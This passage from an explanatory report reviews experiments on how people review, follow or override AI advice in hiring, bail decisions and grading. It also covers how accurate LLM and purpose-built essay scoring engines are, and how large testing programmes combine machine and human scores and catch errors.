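A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each of an applicant's characteristics affected the grade, so these professionals could see that being a woman lowered it.

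The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. A warning and a visible explanation did not get them to correct the AI's bias.

Most professionals would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had, so they had little financial reason to override it. The generic hiring AI was right about 91% of the time on the researchers' data, compared with 85% for the fair one, though neither was tested on new applicants. In interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

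Even so, the professionals did not follow the AI closely. When it gave one applicant a much better grade than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which seems reasonable because following the AI would have paid better. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Those preferences did influence choices, but about as much with either AI as with none.

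The two findings explain why short accounts of the experiment can seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. A weak influence can still matter if it always works in the same direction. Suppose evaluators working alone choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If biased advice switches only six of those choices from the woman to the man, they choose the woman in 46.

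### The same advice, applied unevenly

An algorithm can treat groups equally and still contribute to unequal decisions if people follow its advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

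A second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but also no selective adherence. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

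The clearest field case comes from criminal courts in Kentucky. After an arrest, a judge decides within minutes, usually by telephone, whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. The state used a checklist to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist, in which, for example, a pending case adds 7 points and a prior felony conviction adds 1. Totals up to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the total.

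In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Risk scores were still calculated the same way. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from about 31%, with no similar rise for the high-risk group. Part of the change may have come from judges starting to consider risk levels they had previously ignored. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased releases without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

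Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, part of the blame now falls on the legislature. In a simple model of this idea, a judge requires no money when

chance of misconduct × blame for it < chance of detention × cost of detaining.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would face blame worth 10, and money bail carries a 50% chance of detention, which she counts as a loss of 3. Her expected blame is 2 and her expected loss from detention is 1.5, so she requires money bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 7, her expected blame falls to 1.4 and she does not. In this model, the same advice could also have uneven effects. If the judge expects the blame to fall only to 8 when the defendant is Black, her expected blame is 1.6 and she still requires money bail.

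Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk", and they did so in about half of the cases. American Constitution Society (2018) calculates that following every recommendation would have raised the release rate among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The actual rise is smaller than the one in Albright's study partly because many defendants who have to post money do so, and are released either way.

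According to Albright's slides on the study, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that this widened the racial gap in pretrial release. It also reports that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

Defendants with the same score can have different cases, because judges also hear about the alleged offence. Judges who override more often for everyone may also work where more Black defendants live. The two groups would then be treated unequally at the same checklist score, even if no single judge treated them differently.

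The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and an even-handed algorithm recommends interviewing 500 from each. Evaluators reject 10% of the recommended applicants from A and 30% of those from B, and accept all of the algorithm's rejections. They therefore interview 450 people from A and 350 from B.

If evaluators also rescue some rejected applicants, the gap between the groups' interview rates is

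r × (v_B − v_A) + (1 − r) × (u_A − u_B),

where r is the share the algorithm recommends in each group, v is the share of recommended applicants whom evaluators turn away, and u is the share of rejected applicants whom they rescue. In the example, the gap is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If evaluators also rescue 10% of the rejected applicants from A and none from B, it grows to 15 points.

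The employer may not notice that evaluators override recommendations more often for one group. Suppose 60% of the recommended applicants in each group would do well, and evaluators can't tell which ones when they choose whom to turn away. Then 60% of the people they interview from each group will do well, so the interview results look fair. But if evaluators turn away 150 recommended applicants from group B and 50 from group A, the employer loses 90 good applicants from B and only 30 from A. To find the problem, the employer has to compare how often evaluators override similar recommendations in each group.

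Even when overrides are uneven, assisted decisions may still be fairer than human judgement alone. If these evaluators would have interviewed 400 people from A and 200 from B without the algorithm, its advice has narrowed the gap. But full automation would have given interviews to 500 people from each group. This assumes that the algorithm treats both groups fairly, and many don't.

### Why people follow advice in some studies and reject it in others

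Published agreement rates can make evaluators seem more compliant than they are, because evaluators often reach the algorithm's answer on their own. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so they would have agreed with Dell'Acqua's always-right algorithm that often. Seeing its advice raised agreement to 85%. The advice therefore eliminated only 13 of about 28 disagreements per 100 résumés, or 45%, although the recruiters knew that the algorithm was almost never wrong.

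The table applies the same measure to several studies. The figures for Wilson, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua are rough estimates based on comparing decisions made with and without advice.

| Study | Evaluators and task | Judged first? | Disagreements that ended with the algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | Online participants choosing between equally good candidates | No | About 80% |
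| Almog | Participants classifying blurred pictures | Yes | 79% |
| Cowgill | A company's own screeners reading résumés | No | About 60% |
| Dell'Acqua, always right | Recruiters judging mathematical ability | No | About 45% |
| Dell'Acqua, 85% accurate | Recruiters judging mathematical ability | No | About 25% |
| Awuah and colleagues | Staff and former fellows grading essays with a rubric | Yes | 19% |

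Neither judging first nor professional status explains by itself why some groups followed advice more often than others. Judging first may have made evaluators in Ghana defend their answers, but Almog's participants also answered first and usually gave way. The practitioners in the table followed advice less often than the other participants, but Cowgill's screeners followed it about three times as often as the evaluators in Ghana.

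The results fit better with the difficulty of the task, specifically whether evaluators think they can already tell the right answer. Almog's participants could barely make out the pictures, and Wilson's had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. Recruiters reading a résumé and graders applying a familiar rubric had opinions and mostly kept them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment are a partial exception, because they had little information and still followed the AI only weakly. However, the researchers had asked them beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, so they too may have begun with firm opinions.

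These studies differ in many other ways, and none varied all three features in a single experiment. Teachers sometimes let harsh AI grades stand even though they have their own opinions about their students' work. But if the pattern holds, evaluators are most likely to approve an algorithm's errors when they cannot independently detect them, and to overrule it when they feel sure.

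## What happens when teachers review machine-made grades?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct an easily detected grading error. The 1,339 participants taught at ordinary day schools across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise from her own subject, a list labelling each of the student's five answers right or wrong, and an overall mark of 5 out of 10.

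The mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw work with one, for which it was 2. The researchers also chose at random whether to say the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

The main outcome is the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

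gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

| The 5 was | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the 5 was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Random assignment should keep the two figures close, so the label probably mattered, but its true effect may be closer to 0.20 points than 0.30. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out, on its own, an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

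Seeing an existing mark influenced teachers more than whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. Even when a harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers undid only about half of the three-point error. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or moved to 8, these averages would mean that 46 in 100 kept a colleague's mark and 53 in 100 kept the AI's. Teachers accepted harsh marks more readily from an AI than from a colleague, but they corrected lenient marks even less.

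The teachers did this even though they disliked AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Most of their written reservations were about information an AI would not have, such as a student's illness or trouble at home. One teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back.

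Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems competent to teachers, and they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. If teachers defer to graders they consider able, they should have corrected the AI more. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The effect looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

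Each teacher graded one exercise, no real student depended on the result, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The list of right and wrong answers also removed the hard part of grading. Teachers grading an unmarked essay might rely more on the AI or more on their own reading. Every suggested mark in the experiment was wrong, and no group graded without one, so the results can't show whether AI marks would make teachers' grades better or worse overall. If an AI is usually right, a teacher who defers to it may grade more accurately across all her students' work, even if she does worse on an exercise like this.

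### Grading in university courses

*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in four undergraduate courses in 2023/24, with 271 students and 3,080 short written answers. For each question, the instructor graded about ten randomly chosen answers by hand. Those answers, with their marks and comments, were added to GPT-4's instructions along with the grading criteria. GPT-4 then graded the other 88%, and students received its marks and comments. Students could ask for a human regrade, so although the title calls the grading "AI-assisted", it was close to full automation with a right of appeal.

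The researchers had no true marks to compare the grades with, so they measured how strongly a student's mark on one question correlated with her marks on the others. If a grader's marks are mostly noise, this correlation will be weak. It was slightly stronger for GPT-4's marks than for the instructors', but the difference could easily be due to chance. By this measure, GPT-4 did worse than the instructor in two of the courses and better in one.

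Students asked for a regrade on only 1.4% of answers, and slightly more often when a person had done the grading. The only request that made much difference involved a mistake someone made while copying GPT-4's output into the course website. No student asked for a regrade because a mark was too high, so the requests would not have revealed it if GPT-4 had been too generous. Students were about two percentage points more likely to call their feedback helpful when a person had graded at least one of their answers.

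AI can also help teachers write feedback after they have graded the work. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), 11 teaching assistants on a machine learning course graded 88 students' work and could choose to add comments. For a random selection of submissions, once they had entered the grade, they saw an AI-drafted comment that they could use, edit or ignore. They gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had a draft, and students found that feedback as useful as feedback written without one. Because the teaching assistants saw the draft only after entering the grade, it probably did little to move the grade towards the AI's assessment, as the suggested 5 did in Greece.

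### Practice essays in Brazil

The largest experiment measured what students learned. Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, studied about 19,000 final-year students at 178 public schools in the state of Espírito Santo. The students were preparing for the essay in ENEM, the national exam that largely determines who gets into university.

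In 110 of the schools, students wrote five practice essays on a website that immediately pointed out problems such as spelling mistakes and informal language, and placed the essay on a five-level quality bar. In 55 of these schools, the website also immediately showed a predicted score and matching stock comments. In the other 55, students instead received a score and comments from a human grader about three days later. The graders, who earned roughly $0.85 per essay, could see the problems the software had found but not its predicted score. The remaining 68 schools taught as usual.

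The versions with and without human graders both raised students' essay scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, or roughly 9% of the gap between public and private schools. Adding human graders made no measurable difference to the total. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* breaks the scores down by skill. Formal writing improved by 0.07 standard deviations with human graders and 0.06 without. The part of the essay that proposes a solution to a social problem improved by 0.16 with them and 0.14 without. Analytical skills, where a human reader might have the most to offer, improved by 0.06 in the fully automated version and not at all in the version with human graders.

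The share of students who found the comments on their essays very useful rose by six percentage points, from 44%, but only in schools with human graders. In those schools, 9% of teachers said their time was very insufficient, compared with 23% in schools without the website. The fully automated version barely changed that 23% figure. Yet teachers in both groups that used the website discussed about 35% more essays individually with students, so the classroom teachers in the automated group may have done some of what the hired graders did elsewhere. The experiment shows that the hired graders weren't needed when a teacher was present, but not that the software could replace the teacher. The state went on to buy the fully automated version.

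The study doesn't show what happens when people review machine-made marks, because no grader saw the predicted score and then replaced it with their own. Its software also predates LLMs.

No grading study appears to have compared human-only, AI-assisted and fully automated grading on a real outcome, as the experiment in Ghana did for hiring. The political science trials had no group in which instructors reviewed GPT-4's marks. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) included all three conditions, but it measured how accurate the scores were, not what happened to the students. In that study, ten student teachers and five experienced teachers graded 50 English essays, then could revise their scores after seeing an AI's score, confidence and explanation. Mahinpei and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Pahi and colleagues in which teaching assistants working with an AI gave better feedback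 than either gave alone. This result favours assistance, but it concerns written comments, where a person can keep the good parts of a draft and delete the rest.

Two newer registered trials would fill some of the gaps in the Greek experiment. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade with no AI, with an AI's mark, or with its mark and a short explanation, and to vary whether the mark was correct. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give some of 3,000 teachers a chatbot while they marked a real student's handwritten work, including one version of the chatbot designed to be fair and another to be harsh. Neither registration includes a group in which AI grades alone, and neither reports results.

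### How accurate are the machines?

How far a teacher should defer to a machine's grades depends on how often they are right. In May 2026, a team led from Cambridge published a test of three LLMs on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were current that April but have since been replaced by newer ones. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models' marks fell in the same degree class (one of five, from a first to a fail) as the official marks for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

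The differences between universities probably have more to do with the students' marks than with the models. Marks varied least at Cambridge, and where most essays belong in one class, a grader that put every essay in that class would do well. The models gave nearly the same marks when they graded an essay again, and agreed with one another much more than with the examiners. They also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences.

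The researchers' main criticism is that the models pulled marks towards the middle. An essay that examiners had given 75 received several points less from every model, and one that they had given 50 received several points more. Some of this would happen with a second human examiner too. If two examiners are equally good and their marks have a correlation of r, then on average

second mark = class average + r × (first mark − class average).

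Suppose the class average is 62 and the correlation between two examiners' marks is 0.7. Essays that the first examiner gave 75 would average about 71 from the second, and essays given 50 would average about 54. This is because an unusually high mark is often partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the second examiner. Moderation should already have removed some of that luck from the official marks, so the models may well pull marks toward the average more than a person would. To find out how much more, the researchers would need a second set of examiners to mark the same essays.

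The lack of that comparison also makes it hard to tell how bad a 53% match is. In England's school exams, candidates for one English qualification had only about an even chance of receiving the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them. The University of Cambridge team advises that a person should always decide the final mark. But the team tested models marking alone, so it did not measure whether examiners who saw the models' marks would do better than the models or examiners working alone.

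Machine and human grades can differ even in mathematics, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six models on 28 scripts from a university discrete mathematics exam: Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Pro Extended, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro Extended. When the instructions demanded complete justification, the models' exam totals differed from the human totals by an average of 12 to 18 points, depending on the model. The differences fell to between 8 and 14 points when the instructions told the models to give credit for sound but incomplete ideas.

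The more generous instructions did not reliably improve the ranking of students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few scripts, that drop could be due to chance. An instructor can correct a model that marks everyone ten points too low by adding ten points to each total, but this won't fix a ranking that puts a weak student above a strong one, so somebody has to read the scripts.

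Some disagreements arise because the model was not given the course's rules. In Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *When LLMs Help*, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, graded 30 students' solutions to a five-part proof question at Princeton. For solution quality, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same rubric grade 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of solutions, while the model agreed with either group on only 33%. It often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course didn't require. An instructor could give the model much of this missing information by writing it into the rubric.

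Large testing programmes mostly use engines built for the purpose, which do better on their narrower task. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes the engine for the essay in the ACT, an American college admissions test. The engine measures 39 features of an essay, and a statistical model trained on about 8,900 human-scored essays converts them into scores from 1 to 6. On 5,128 new essays, its score for ideas and analysis matched a human rater's about 71% of the time, while two human raters gave the same score 68% of the time. A machine's scores can match each of two raters' scores more often than the raters match each other, because the machine doesn't add a second person's inconsistency. Matching scores is also easier because raters give about 71% of essays a 3 or a 4.

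New Zealand uses a similar approach in its national writing assessment. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports an independent review of the system's first live run, in May 2026. The review found that 84.5% of the machine's total scores were within one point of the human score.

### How large tests combine scores

The Greek teachers saw a mark and decided whether to change it. Large testing programmes usually avoid this by obtaining marks independently and using a fixed rule to combine them or choose between them. The Texas Education Agency, for example, says human scorers don't see the engine's score for the answers routed to them, so it can't influence theirs.

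Averaging two independent marks removes some of the error in each. If each marker's errors have a standard deviation of s and the two markers' errors have a correlation of c, then the error in the average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + c) / 2).

If each marker's typical error, s, is 4 points, averaging their two grades reduces it to 2.8 points when their errors are unrelated and to 3.5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both markers always make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all. An engine trained on human scores is likely to share some of the scorers' habits, so averaging its grade with a teacher's may reduce the error less than averaging two grades with unrelated errors.

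Exam programmes used such rules before machines did any grading. Estonia gives its school-leaving essays the mean of two examiners' scores, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). In Brazil, two people mark each official ENEM essay out of 1,000. If their totals differ by more than 100 points, or their marks for any one skill differ by more than 80, a third person marks the essay, and the two closest scores normally decide the result. If the third marker agrees with neither, a board of experienced graders decides the score.

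A testing programme can use an automated scoring engine to replace one of its human readers or to check a human reader's score. The GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, at one time used its engine only as a check. If the engine and a human reader gave similar scores, the human's score counted. If they didn't, a second person read the essay, and only the human scores counted. Rupp, Bridgeman and a colleague (2017) argued that the machine's score should also count towards the result. Otherwise, the programme pays for the machine's score and then discards it whenever it agrees with the human's.

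| Test | Who marks every essay | Further human reading |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | A machine and a person | A third reader, if the two differ by more than a point; that reader's score replaces both |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | A machine and a person | – |
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | A machine | 10% of essays |
| Texas | A machine | About a quarter of answers; the person's score stands |
| New Zealand | A machine | Many essays, especially near the pass mark |

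The Massachusetts entries come from *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, published by the state's education department (DESE). New Zealand and Texas both delegate, but they send different cases to people. Texas sends answers the engine is likely to score wrongly, while New Zealand sends the work of students whose result could change because of a small scoring error. A student far above the pass mark would pass even if her score were off by two points.

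The ACT rarely needs its third reader, who scores an essay when the engine and a human rater are more than a point apart. In the test data, this happened on about one essay in 200 for each aspect of writing. The rule therefore protects against large errors, while ordinary one-point disagreements are handled by adding the two scores. It can't catch essays that the engine and the human rater misjudge in the same way.

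### Who notices a wrong mark?

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, saw her students' preliminary state test results in the summer of 2025 and thought some essay scores were wrong. The district's assistant superintendent reread three essays. Two were off by one or two points, and she gave the third a 6 out of 7 where the machine had given it 0. The district told the state, whose contractor found that a temporary technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts. The contractor rescored them, and the state resolved the problem in early August, before families received their full reports.

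The fault affected fewer than one essay in 500. An accuracy study would not have predicted it, because the engine had malfunctioned rather than misjudged a difficult kind of essay.

The state could easily have missed the problem in its own check. If people reread a random 10% of essays, they would have seen about 140 of the 1,400, scattered among 75,000 others. Human and machine scores often differ by a point even when everything is working, so 140 extra disagreements would hardly change the overall agreement rate. A reader who looked only at the largest differences would have had a better chance of noticing, since a 0 for a good essay is hard to mistake for a difference of opinion. But a random sample is meant to measure the engine's average performance, and it gives a student with a wrong mark only a one in ten chance of a second reading.

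Unlike such a reader, the teacher knew how these students usually wrote and had a reason to care about three essays out of 750,000. The state had also given districts the results early and time to report problems. Her complaint led to corrections for students whose own teachers had noticed nothing.

Texas relies more heavily on complaints, and charges $50 for a rescore unless the score goes up. Dallas's school district risked the fee on thousands of tests, but in the article carried by the Longview News-Journal, one of its principals said parents at his school were unlikely to do the same. Most students there come from low-income families. Schools have their own reason to request rescores, because test results affect their public ratings. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that rescoring raised the scores of 38 campuses in Arlington in December 2025, lifting some schools' ratings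 by a whole letter grade.

By late July 2025, Texas had raised the scores of nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 reading tests submitted for human rescoring, or 28%. A rescore can't lower a score, so rescoring would produce many increases and no decreases even if the engine were perfectly fair. If two markers differ on 32% of essays, as the ACT's human raters do, and neither is harsher, about 16% of essays will go up on a second reading by chance. Districts also choose which tests to submit, which raises the share further. A Texas court found that the Dallas figures showed that the engine and a person had disagreed, but not which of them was right.

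The results for third graders, who are eight or nine years old, are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 of their tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% gained at least 4 points out of 10. The scoring rules may partly explain why the gains were so large. In the 2024 tests, an essay that earned 0 for its ideas automatically earned 0 for grammar and spelling as well, and the reported score was double the rubric score. A reader who gave the ideas a 1 instead of a 0 could therefore add between 2 and 6 points. But the rules don't explain why so many of the disagreements favoured the student. Either the district was very good at choosing which tests to submit, or the engine marked these children too low. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays, and recording decreases as well as increases, could settle the question.

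Routine reviews, like complaints, can uncover errors after grading. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported on an annual review in which experts rescored brief typed answers, such as a number or a phrase. About 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams gained points. The automated engine had not scored any of those answers, so the errors did not come from AI marking.

Appeals mostly correct marks that are too low. The political science students never contested a generous mark, and a teacher has little reason to report that an essay worth a 2 got a 6. Massachusetts selects essays for human review regardless of their mark, but in the younger grades nine out of ten over-marked essays never reach a human reader.

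## How far does the case for full automation extend to other hiring?

In the Ghana experiment, GPT-4 replaced people at one task, grading short essays against a rubric. Recruiters also search for candidates, interview them and choose among finalists, and an algorithm that does one of these tasks well may do another badly. Some newer studies report large gains from AI in hiring, but in the largest of them the AI conducted interviews and people still decided whom to hire.

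### AI interviewers and human decisions

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a firm in the Philippines that recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. The firm received about 70,000 applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could ask their own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

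Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, so the offer rate was 12% higher with the AI. The share of applicants who started the job was 18% higher, and the share still employed a month later was 17% higher. Only 13% of the firm's recruiters had expected retention to rise, while 48% had expected it to fall.

Part of the gain came from making more offers, as it did in Ghana. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates in both groups, but those who accepted one after an AI interview were 6% more likely to start work. Combining 12% more offers with a 6% higher starting rate gives 1.12 × 1.06 ≈ 1.19, close to the 18% rise in starts. About two-thirds of that rise came from the extra offers and a third from the higher starting rate. If recruiters had merely lowered their standards, more of the people they chose would probably have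 dropped out. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of the paper, add that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

The likely reason is that recruiters had better information. The AI covered more topics on average, and applicants' answers to it had more of the features that predict an offer in human-led interviews, such as back-and-forth. The revised paper also emphasises that the AI asked its questions more uniformly, while still responding to what each applicant said. When many recruiters conduct interviews, some of the apparent differences between applicants are differences between interviewers.

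The experiment also changed whether the evaluator had conducted the interview. Recruiters evaluated the applicants they interviewed themselves, as well as those the AI interviewed. They gave applicants the AI had interviewed higher interview scores, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Some of the gain may therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer evaluate the applicant. A firm could do that without AI by having recruiters evaluate recordings of each other's interviews.

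None of this tests whether the AI would have made better decisions than the recruiters about whom to offer jobs. Testing that would require another group of applicants, for whom a fixed rule turned the interview and test results into a decision. In Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, Jabarian says that firms cannot yet hand the in-depth evaluation of candidates entirely to AI. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he says that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

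### What an AI interview adds to a résumé

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the interview. Applicants spend 30 to 40 minutes answering questions and doing a short coding task, and the AI rates each of their skills from "not familiar" to "senior". Recruiters choose finalists, whom a hiring manager interviews and passes or fails. The hiring managers in these experiments did not know which finalists' AI reports the recruiters had seen.

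The first experiment used 1,108 applicants who had all completed the AI interview. For a random half, recruiters saw the résumé and an automated résumé score. For the other half, they also saw the AI's report. Of the finalists chosen without the report, 29% passed, compared with 46% of those chosen with it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

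The second experiment put the AI interview into an ordinary recruitment process with 34,493 applicants for one job. About 54% of the finalists from the AI route passed, compared with 34% from the conventional one. Each route had only 35 finalists, so this is a difference between 19 and 12 people. The standard error of the gap is 12 percentage points, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for finalists' characteristics gives a larger and statistically clearer gap of 26 points. Together, the two experiments make a benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

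The report helped because it contained facts the recruiters did not have. In the second experiment, 21% of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but, in the AI's judgement, showed no proficiency in it. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgements. The résumé score did little to distinguish the best applicants, since more than 35 people in each group had a perfect score. Recruiters who saw the report chose finalists who had lower résumé scores but demonstrated better skills.

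In the first experiment, both groups of recruiters had an algorithm's score, and people made every choice. Aka and colleagues were therefore comparing two forms of algorithmic assistance, one with more information than the other. Their results are a good reason to give recruiters an AI interview report, but provide little evidence about whether to remove the recruiters. Aka and colleagues also expect smaller benefits in senior jobs. In the platform's past data, adding the report raised the chance that a candidate who passed was ranked above one who failed from 62% to 79% for junior roles, and from 78% to 86% for other roles.

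The second experiment did automate one decision, though perhaps not intentionally. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Recruiters could still choose them but in practice did not consider them, so the interview requirement eliminated about 19,000 people without anyone judging their applications. Some were probably less interested in changing jobs. Five months later, 16% of those who had not completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed it and failed. Applicants also spent about 53 hours on AI interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

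### When AI and recruiters judge the same interviews

The experiment in *A Brave New World of Hiring* comes closer to testing the human decision itself. Applicants for three kinds of technology job in the United States recorded answers to interview questions. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews independently. A year later, the researchers used LinkedIn to check whether applicants had found a job, whether they were employed and whether they had reached a senior position, and found outcomes for 835 of them. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores, and they outperformed measures taken from applicants' CVs by a similar margin.

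The recruiters made errors that an algorithm can avoid. Their scores and accuracy varied with the time of day. They tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for later ones, and they bunched their scores together, which hid differences between applicants. Kuncel and colleagues suspected that similar inconsistency was behind the poor record of expert judgement. These errors suggest that recruiters would sometimes override the AI for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

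A measure can be twice as predictive as another and still be weak, since a correlation of 0.10 is twice one of 0.05. The result may also be partly circular. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the platform that supplied the interviews, so some employers who later considered these applicants may have screened them with the same tool. If they did, its scores would partly be predicting its own later recommendations. Recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the study compares human judgement with automated judgement but doesn't test AI-assisted judgement. It still supports automation more directly than the AI interview experiments do, because the AI and the recruiters judged the same material.

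An employer could improve its scoring and still end up with weaker hires if good applicants drop out before it scores them. Asking for a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or about 53%, compared with asking for no interview. A live online interview with a person cut it by only 17 points. Recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete them.

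### Which applicants the algorithm favours

In the same experiment, the AI's shortlists would have included over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' shortlists, and over 7 points more people from racial groups underrepresented in technology. But a Danish study of a different tool found the opposite for gender.

Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, an algorithm has shown them a list of recommended candidates before they search. Recruiters can use the list or skip it, and they decide whom to contact. The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often qualified women and qualified men were selected:

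fairness ratio = share of qualified women selected / share of qualified men selected

A ratio of 1 means that qualified women and qualified men had the same chance of making the list. If a list included 40 of 1,000 qualified women and 50 of 1,000 qualified men, the ratio would be 0.8.

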